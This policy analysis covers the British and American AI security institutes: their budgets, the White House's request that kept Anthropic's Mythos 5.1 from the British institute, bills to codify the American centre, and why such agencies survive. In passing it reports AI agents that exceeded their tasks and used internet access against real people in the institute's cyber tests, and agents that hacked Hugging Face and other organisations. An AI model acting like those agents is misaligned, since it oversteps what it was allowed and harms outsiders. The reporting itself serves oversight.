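The British institute's budget fell on paper from £66 million to £60 million in April 2026, while it had more capable models to test and ministers gave it more to do. The £120 million in the October Budget more than reverses that cut, unless the Treasury took it from money already meant for the institute or spreads it very thinly. The new money followed a summer of public incidents with AI agents, so it probably reflects ministers' worry at the time as well as a lasting commitment.

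The end of a loan threatens the American centre's budget more than a hostile vote does. The centre had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it on loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Unless Congress approves an increase before that money runs out, the centre will have to test more models with a third less money, even though nobody in Congress has voted to cut its budget.

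## Can one government cut another's institute off from the models?

One government can cut another's institute off, at least for a time and from particular models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute certainly went without. On 12 October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but did not say whether these included Mythos 5.1.

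### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and offered it only to vetted American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. In June a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to get Mythos and Fable early.

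Whitehall officials feared that AISI would stop getting the most advanced models, a government source said in a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but they had no confirmation. By August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

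Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, played down the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so the company had not singled out AISI. He added that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to follow how fast AI is advancing, but weaker if the aim is to find and fix flaws, because testing OpenAI's safeguards reveals little about Anthropic's.

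### What the White House asked for

The request, which Politico reported on 24 September, came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

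There is good evidence that the request was made, but nobody has published its text or date. Without the date, no one can be sure that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of it. When Anthropic released the model, it said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, which suggests that the government had some say. OpenAI does not appear to have withheld anything by then.

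The request put American testing first but did not ban British testing. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with such a rule if American testers had already finished with the model. Trump's order of June 2026 similarly asks developers to give the US government a head start. But if the American review delays British access until after a model's release, British testers lose the chance to get flaws fixed before release.

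### "Blocked" and "resumed"

Some reports described a larger loss of access than anyone had confirmed. The headline of Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, presented withholding only as a possibility, but the article's summary stated, citing reports, that AISI "won’t be granted access" to the two companies' new models. After the October announcement, Infosecurity Magazine wrote that AISI had resumed testing frontier models and that the Trump administration had previously blocked access for every testing body outside the United States.

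The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Kanishka Narayan said in his speech on 12 October that the government had worked for weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. "Retain" implies that AISI never lost its access, but a minister who preferred not to admit a loss would also choose that word.

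Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption may also be misleading. It is almost exactly the time between Politico's report and Narayan's speech, so it may reflect when the news came out rather than how long AISI lacked access. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for about three weeks when Politico published, and it may still not have the model.

AISI had also stopped some testing for reasons unrelated to the dispute over access. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of this work in the last week of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating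 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Secrecy by the government and companies makes the confusion worse. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, and Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on such tests. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that Google refused at first to confirm whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and waited until lawmakers complained to say that it had. Outsiders learn that AISI has missed a model only if an official or a company mentions it, so there may be other, unreported cases.

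### What AISI has tested since

The only model Narayan named in October was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced it on 30 September, while still taking part in the American government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. British testers were working on the model within 12 days, while access was still restricted.

On 1 December AISI published results from testing GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that took five months to build and secure. It told the models only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Both succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

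The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no human defenders, and a router mistake let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. The institute also ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so it still had privileged access to OpenAI's models after the dispute. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models. There is no comparable public evidence yet for Anthropic's newest models.

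| Model | What is publicly known about AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Tested before release, according to ministers |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release in early September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Withheld at release; no confirmation that AISI has received it since |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October, during its restricted launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested with safeguards disabled; results published on 1 December |

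### Why money did not help

AISI is the best-funded body of its kind. Its money pays for staff, computers and research, but no developer sells early access to its models. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which it won by earning their trust, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. The companies benefit too. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. But such help gives a company a reason to cooperate only while cooperation is not much of a burden.

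The White House can do serious harm to a company that refuses its requests. Anthropic learned this in June, when export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shut out even its own foreign employees, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). After that, a company had to consider what might follow if it refused even a polite request from the White House, whereas the British government could make no comparable threat.

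Google DeepMind's London headquarters offers Britain less protection than it might seem to, because the parent company is American and cooperates with the American review process. AISI's San Francisco office, announced in 2024, helps the institute hire people and stay in touch with developers, but it doesn't solve the problem because its staff still work for a foreign government.

AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they were a better fallback when AI was advancing more slowly. The institute now describes progress in cyber abilities since April 2026 as "striking" and sees no evidence that it will slow.

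### The network of institutes

The institutes already had an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States in the chair. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They wanted to share research, agree on good ways of testing and help countries with less expertise take part. For an early joint exercise they chose Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published, so they didn't need any company's permission.

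In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year, and emphasized the technical measurement of what AI systems can do. This made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, but it also moved the network further from any political role in which members might defend one another.

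There is no sign that the network protected AISI in 2026. Its members had never promised to share unreleased models, which belong to companies, and it could not overrule the American government, which was itself a member. Narayan credited the outcome to direct talks with the US government and the developers. Some took place at the UN General Assembly in New York, and others at a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Shared methods make British results more useful to American officials, so the network may still have helped indirectly by giving them a reason for goodwill, but it could not guarantee access.

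### A treaty, a legal duty or reciprocal testing?

A treaty could oblige governments to let each other's institutes test new models. Burnham argued at the UN in September for a "single set of global principles and standards", but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The treaty would also need the consent of the government it was meant to restrain. Even if the United States signed, it would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave for the September request. A narrower agreement between Britain and the United States has better prospects. If the White House only wants to go first, it could accept a limit on how long the British must wait. A later president could still abandon the agreement, but would have to do so openly.

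Parliament could instead require developers to give AISI access before they sell a model in Britain. This would help if a company were merely reluctant, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Parliament could write a broader law, but if an American export control forbade what the British law required, a developer could not obey both. It would probably obey its own government and leave the British market, which is much smaller than the American one.

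The European Union has a larger market and a binding AI Act, yet it has had similar trouble. The Act's reach is uncertain where a developer blocks a model in Europe, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic announced the model and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to provide it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got GPT-6 Astra about a week after release. AISI had both companies' models earlier, with no law requiring access. This suggests that governments have so far got models faster through trust than through legislation. The comparison is imperfect, since ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act and the European Commission could not fine developers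 of the riskiest models until August 2026.

Under reciprocal testing, each country would let the other's institute examine its models or would accept the other's results. Although Britain has no leading model to offer in exchange, it could offer skilled work, which the much smaller American centre needs. A joint evaluation would also let British testers start at the same time as American ones. But the centre does not decide who gets a model, as the disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6 showed, so an agreement between the two institutes would not bind the White House or the developers. If British access depended on such an arrangement, AISI might also hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed an American company or the administration.

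The British government's longer-term answer is to depend less on foreign technology. It has committed £1.6 billion to British AI, £500 million of it for companies and the rest for hardware. A strong British developer would give ministers something to bargain with and give AISI a model that no foreign government could withhold. AISI would still need to test American models, because attackers would still use them against people in Britain.

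## Would a statute protect the institutes?

A statute would make the institutes harder to abolish and their mandates harder to rewrite. It would give much less protection to their budgets, leaders or freedom to publish, where the American centre has had most of its trouble. Three American bills would establish the centre in law, but Congress has passed none of them. In Britain, Labour has promised AI legislation since 2024 but has not yet introduced a bill.

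### Three bills for the American centre

The main argument for codification is continuity. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind two of the bills, told a House hearing early in 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that he also wanted Congress to codify the centre, and the disagreement is about what the law should contain.

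The Future of AI Innovation Act is the oldest of the three. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk reports, and two Democrats and two Republicans reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the head of NIST to set up the centre within 90 days. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The centre would also have to consult a consortium that includes civil society, which Lutnick left out of his list of partners in 2025. But the section on the centre doesn't mention a director or a budget.

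Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has got further, winning unanimous approval from the House Science Committee on 25 June. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version of the bill from three days before the vote, would keep the centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would let the centre run both classified and unclassified tests, under agreements that would remain voluntary. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.

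Two of its provisions address weaknesses that became clear in 2026. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy, whereas the centre was barely involved in the decisions on Mythos and Fable. The secretary could also hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which would narrow the pay gap with AI companies.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave the centre for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, the bill used the lower figure because the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million on what such a bill could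 authorise.

The third text, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte drafted with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is much more ambitious. It would place the centre directly under the commerce secretary, outside NIST, and authorise $100 million a year for three years. The centre would license private auditors to inspect the largest developers and could refer matters arising from the audits to the attorney general. It could also charge the auditors and developers fees and spend the money without an appropriation from Congress. The draft lists a model "evading control" among the catastrophic risks. The other two bills don't mention loss of control, although both are broad enough to allow some work on it.

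| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Referred to a Senate committee in February 2026 | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 | Discussion draft of June 2026; sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately |
| Place in government | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Choice of director | Not specified | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
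| Authorised money | No sum for the centre | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Testing by the centre | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, alongside compulsory private audits |
| Publication of test results | No duty | Director's choice | No duty for single tests; must summarise audit findings |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After three years |

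### Can any of them pass?

All three bills will lapse unless they become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In late November Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI bill through the House before the January deadline, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper's description of the bill, which includes $100 million a year until 2029, matches the Great American AI Act. Even if the House passed it in December, the Senate would have only a few weeks to do the same.

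*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes, or a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. The centre's supporters will therefore still need Republican votes. A modest codification should be the easiest to agree on, since the administration has already endorsed the idea.

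Congress, however, has shifted its attention from the centre to rules for companies. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would restrict what states can require of developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

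Other proposals would give the most important testing to bodies other than the centre. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit their models to the National Security Agency for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Either law would strengthen American oversight of AI but could leave the centre with little to do.

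### Britain's promised bill

The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules for AI developers, but did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. By the summer of 2025 ministers had put the plan off for at least a year, in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. They had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

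Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI Authority, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support. The Commons business committee's call for a regulator carries more weight because it has cross-party backing, though the government doesn't have to accept it.

The committee's plan would also protect the institute indirectly. The committee wants the institute to supply technical evidence to the regulator. If Parliament required the regulator to obtain such evidence, a minister who closed the institute would have to find another source or leave the regulator unable to do its job. That requirement may protect the institute better than a clause stating that it shall exist.

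No British statute can bind a later Parliament, and a government with a Commons majority can usually repeal what it dislikes, but repeal takes time. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils, had its own statute. Ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish it, but it did not close until March 2015, after Parliament had passed another act. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first days as prime minister, without needing an act.

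In 2012 the commission transferred its own auditing work and most of its staff to private firms, so it was much weaker by the time it closed. The statute gave the commission's defenders more than four years to argue their case, but it didn't keep the commission working as before.

### How often do governments close their agencies?

Political scientists have measured how long American agencies last and reached very different answers. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman (1976) traced 175 organisations that existed within federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. Businesses had failed at about twice the rate over the same period. Kaufman's figures made closure look unlikely, though he did not conclude that agencies are immortal.

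His method made agencies look safer than they were, because he started with the organisations of 1923 and so missed every agency that the government created after that year and closed before 1973. David Lewis (2002) corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He used the official government manual to follow agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62% of them had ended by 1997. Part of the difference may come from what each researcher counted as an ending, which is a matter of judgement when a government merges, moves and renames its offices. Lewis's sample is still the better guide for a young institute, because it includes agencies that closed soon after they were created.

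Lewis also found that an agency was more likely to be terminated once its opponents, or politicians from a different party than its founders, gained power. The American centre fits this description, since a Democratic administration created it and a Republican one inherited it after 14 months. The British institute also passed from Conservative to Labour ministers, but that was a much milder test.

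It is harder to establish whether a statute helps. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis compared 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Those Congress created by statute were better insulated from the president than those the executive branch set up itself. Insulation means features such as fixed terms for leaders, a bipartisan governing board, or a place outside the ordinary departments. In later work, Lewis found that insulated agencies also lasted longer.

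This does not prove that a statute alone prolongs an agency's life. An agency with a statute probably had strong support before the law passed, and that support may be what keeps it alive. The insulating features in a statute may also matter more than the statute itself. None of the three American bills gives the director a fixed term or creates a governing board, and all three leave the centre inside the Commerce Department. The bills would give the centre a statutory basis without most of the features that Lewis associated with durability.

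### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. The office was better designed than anything the present bills propose. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties so that neither could control it.

The Office of Technology Assessment lasted 23 years. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, a trivial part of the federal budget, but closing it let them show they were serious about that promise. They left it out of the spending law for 1996, and it shut at the end of September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it still exists in law, without money, staff or premises.

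The office was close to the American centre in size and subject, but it belonged to Congress, which closed it. The centre is part of the executive, and Congress has so far protected NIST's budget from the president. A hostile president would therefore need Congress's agreement to close the centre in the same way, or would have to find another method.

### What happened to statutory agencies in 2025

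In 2025 the Trump administration found several other ways. The closest precedent for the centre is the Minority Business Development Agency, also part of the Commerce Department. President Nixon created it by executive order in 1969, and it had no statute until 2021, when Congress gave it one and made its head subject to Senate confirmation. That is more protection than any of the three bills would give the centre.

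In March 2025 Trump ordered this agency and six other bodies to eliminate whatever the law did not require and reduce the rest to the legal minimum. The Commerce Department then removed nearly all the agency's staff. A group of states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island ordered the administration to reverse the cuts at this agency and two of the others.

The statute mattered in that case because it gave the judge something to enforce. The administration could not just declare that the agency had ended, and the states could point to duties that it was no longer performing. If the agency had still rested on Nixon's order, Trump could have revoked it, and the states would have had a much weaker case. But the lawsuit came after the staff had left. A court can order a government to take people back, but it can't make specialists return once they have found other jobs, which people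 who test frontier models can easily do.

The United States Agency for International Development was far larger than either institute, and a 1998 law had established it as a separate agency. In early 2025 the administration froze its spending, dismissed most of its staff and cancelled most of its programmes. On 1 July the State Department took over what was left, although Congress had not voted to abolish the agency.

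The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a useful test of the Great American AI Act's fees, because it too has income that doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress, drawn from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter. Income that protects an agency from Congress does little to protect it from a director who doesn't want to spend the money. Under the draft act, the commerce secretary would choose the director, who would likewise decide whether to charge fees at all.

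Governments can also neglect a statutory body. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, exists under the same 2020 act that both House texts would amend to create the centre. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February 2026 that the committee had held no public meeting since Trump returned to office.

These cases come from one unusually aggressive administration, and the courts were still hearing several of them at the end of 2025. They show that an administration willing to risk lawsuits can do most of the damage before a court stops it, but they do not show that statutes are useless.

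### The European and Korean laws

The European AI Office is in a stronger position, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in January 2024 with only an internal decision. Its strength comes from the AI Act, which makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to work through the office. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

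A commissioner who disliked the office could deny it staff or tell it to go easy on companies. But someone in the Commission would still have to supervise the developers and receive their documents. To remove that duty, the Commission would have to propose a change to the act and persuade the European Parliament and most national governments to agree. The office is therefore harder to abolish than either the British or the American body. This legal protection does not guarantee early access to models, as the slow arrival of Mythos at the EU's cybersecurity agency suggested.

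South Korea's AI Basic Act does not stop a minister from closing the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state-funded research institute, and the National Assembly passed the act a month later. The act names the institute and lists its tasks, but it provides only that the science minister "may" operate such an institute and that the government may fund it.

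The Korean institute survived a change of president and governing party in June 2025. The act did not take effect until January 2026, so it cannot have compelled the new government to keep the institute. Politicians from both main parties had voted for the act, and their agreement probably protected the institute more than the legal text did.

The European example suggests that a body becomes hard to remove when other people's legal duties depend on it. The Great American AI Act would create a similar dependence by having the centre license auditors and receive reports of serious incidents. If the centre stopped working, companies would not know which auditors they could use or where to send their reports, so they would have their own reasons to complain. The two more modest bills would not create this dependence, because everything companies do under them is voluntary.

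### What would have gone differently in 2025 and 2026?

If Congress had passed the AI Security and Innovation Act before Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department could not legally have closed the institute in January 2025. The months of doubt about its future would have been less severe, and staff might have been easier to keep. Lutnick could not have renamed it or removed its legal duties in June 2025 without going back to Congress. He could still have announced new priorities, since the bill lets the director take any further action needed for the centre's work.

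Had the bill been law in April 2026, the White House could still have removed Collin Burns, because the secretary appoints the director and nothing in the bill limits dismissal. Congress could add a fixed term, or allow dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. Either change would make an abrupt removal easier to challenge, but it might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court has become less willing to accept limits on the president's power to remove officials.

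The reported halt to published assessments would also have been legal under the bill. The bill leaves publication to the director, who can lose the job at any time and so is unlikely to defy an instruction to wait. Releasing information from a company would require that company's consent. The secretary would have to send two committees of Congress a yearly report comparing American and foreign systems and describing dangerous new abilities, but could tone it down. A stronger bill would require the centre to publish its findings within a fixed time, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It would also require the centre to tell Congress whenever someone outside the centre asked for a delay.

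Congress would still have decided the centre's funding each year, because an authorisation does not provide money. It would only have given the centre's supporters an agreed figure to ask for.

A British act would have similar strengths and weaknesses. It could set the institute's duties in law, require it to report to Parliament, and require ministers to win a vote before closing it. The Treasury would still set its budget, and ministers would probably still choose its leaders. The act could also require developers to give the institute access, though that duty would be of little use against an American export control.

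### The danger of a narrow mandate

Codification could also do harm by fixing a mandate that is too narrow or soon out of date. Kratsios supports a statute, but he told the House hearing that the centre should concentrate on standards, "what NIST is really good at". The Senate bill comes close to that. Its mission statement is about helping others to develop voluntary practices, and an official who wanted the centre to stop testing frontier models could cite it. At present such an official would have to overrule Lutnick's list of tasks, which explicitly includes testing. A later commerce secretary who wanted to expand the centre's work could rewrite that list in a day, but would need Congress to amend a statute.

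Definitions can date just as quickly. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for covered models at 10^26 computing operations. A dangerous model that took less computing power to train would fall outside their rules for developers until Congress changed the number. The AI Security and Innovation Act avoids this by directing officials to define the systems it covers by their characteristics and abilities, and to update the definition when appropriate. This is the better approach for such a fast-changing technology, although it lets a hostile official choose a definition that covers very little.

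The expiry dates could make it easier to justify closing the centre, which has no end date now. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act in 2027, the section on the centre would lapse in 2030, in the second year of the next presidency. The Commerce Department could keep the centre going under its older powers, as it does today, but an administration that wanted to close it could say that Congress had let it expire.

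These objections are a reason to write a better bill. A broad list of duties with testing at the top, a definition that officials must update, and no expiry date would avoid most of them. The unanimous committee vote in June suggests that members of both parties would accept a statute of some kind. It is much less clear whether they would accept one that requires the centre to publish its findings or makes its director hard to dismiss, and the present bills address neither question.

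## What has kept the institutes alive without a statute?

Both institutes still exist, though no law obliged either government to keep them. Four things might explain this: the emphasis on security, support from the AI industry, alarming incidents, and staff with skills that the rest of government lacks. A good explanation has to account for the institutes' survival in the spring of 2025, when the Trump administration could most easily have closed the American one, and in the summer of 2026, when Burnham broke up the British one's department. It should also account for what they failed to get, such as more American funding.

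### Did "security" make the work acceptable?

If the security label protected the institutes, governments that disliked "safety" should have tolerated the same tests under another name. This is roughly what happened in the United States, where Lutnick attacked the old institute but kept its tests for national security risks. Some of NIST's supporters had expected the security argument to work. On 10 March 2025, while the administration was cutting staff, eight organisations, including the technology lobby TechNet and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Lutnick in NIST's defence. The letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" but did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

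But Lutnick may not have needed much persuading. At his confirmation hearing, weeks before the letter, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, Fortune reported. The name he chose also contains "standards" and "innovation" but not "security".

The security label explains less of the institute's survival in Britain, where Labour was never hostile to safety, though it may have helped with money. HM Treasury listed the extra £120 million under "AI Security", alongside cyber defence and protection against biological threats. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), Healey said in the Budget that national security was the first duty of any government. But the label did not protect the institute from the White House, which asked developers to hold back new models, citing the security of American systems.

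The emphasis on security can also move the work to other agencies. Trump's order of June 2026 made the NSA, CISA and the Treasury responsible for the classified tests and gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role, as the Brennan Center pointed out. If dangerous models are mainly a security problem, a president can reasonably ask why a standards agency should test them.

The Brennan Center's Amos Toh objects more broadly that this approach invites secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The American record supports him on secrecy. The June order lets the NSA director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office, and the reported halt to the centre's own assessments came a week later. The British institute also keeps some of its methods secret, but it still publishes findings that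 embarrass companies. This suggests that a security mandate makes secrecy easier to justify but does not make it inevitable.

Toh's objection about neglected harms applies to both countries. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, and the American centre's list of tasks does not mention privacy or civil rights. An analysis of 10,068 public comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, published in Tech Policy Press, found that almost 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. A small testing body does not have to cover everything, since other regulators already deal with privacy and consumer protection, but people who care mainly about those harms have less reason to defend an institute that ignores them.

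### The companies that want government testing

American companies asked for an institute before the government decided its future, as we would expect if industry support kept the institutes alive. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, including companies and universities, asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). That July, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those urging Congress to give the institute a statute. They argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because of its risks, and that trusted guidelines would speed up adoption.

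In early March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, supporting the institute by name. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reports that NIST lost 73 probationary staff around the same time. That was far fewer than the 500 dismissals predicted in February, but no evidence shows that the letters were the reason.

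Industry support has been much less effective at winning money. In a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a coalition asked House appropriators for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington to ask for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Yet Congress has not increased the centre's funding since 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

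Industry support therefore explains the centre's survival better than its growth. Lutnick had promised to free innovators from unnecessary rules, so he would have struggled to justify closing a voluntary body that many of them wanted. But few companies depend on the centre's tests in their daily work. Far more use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines. When lobbyists feared in February 2026 that the administration might remove parts it considered "woke", trade groups for banks, carmakers and cable companies joined the technology industry in defending the framework, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026).

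In Britain, industry failed to save the institute's parent department in July 2026, but the institute got more money in October. techUK had asked for the increase in its Budget submission and called it a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). It had also asked for financial help for small firms adopting AI and an investment credit for open-source AI, but ministers provided neither. So ministers probably funded the institute because they already wanted to, and techUK's support only made the decision easier to defend.

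If officials believe that developers' goodwill keeps their institute open, they may hesitate to publish an awkward finding or to support stronger powers. A well-funded voluntary tester suits developers because it finds flaws without charge and cannot stop a release. Altman asked for more testing money while opposing any requirement for government approval before a model's release. Reuters noted that such requirements could hurt the industry's profits, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

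OpenAI later changed its position. In September, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the company asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations that a model would have to undergo before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI therefore supports binding tests in principle, though it could still fight over the details.

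So far the British institute's findings show no obvious sign of dependence on developers. When it disclosed in August that agents had misbehaved in its cyber tests, it identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Representative Casar. The institute depends on developers for access to models, as the loss of Mythos 5.1 showed, but not for its budget. Ministers have been less careful with the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A similar gift to the institute would make its tests cheaper, but the companies could use the threat of withdrawing it as leverage.

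### The incidents of 2026

Alarming events cannot explain why the institutes survived 2025, because the most serious ones came later. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. If such events create support for government testing, support for both institutes should have grown in the second half of 2026.

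AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presents the British institute's October funding as a response to growing concern about AI and cyber-attacks. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers also gave the institute a role, alongside the National Cyber Security Centre, in developing ways to contain rogue agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

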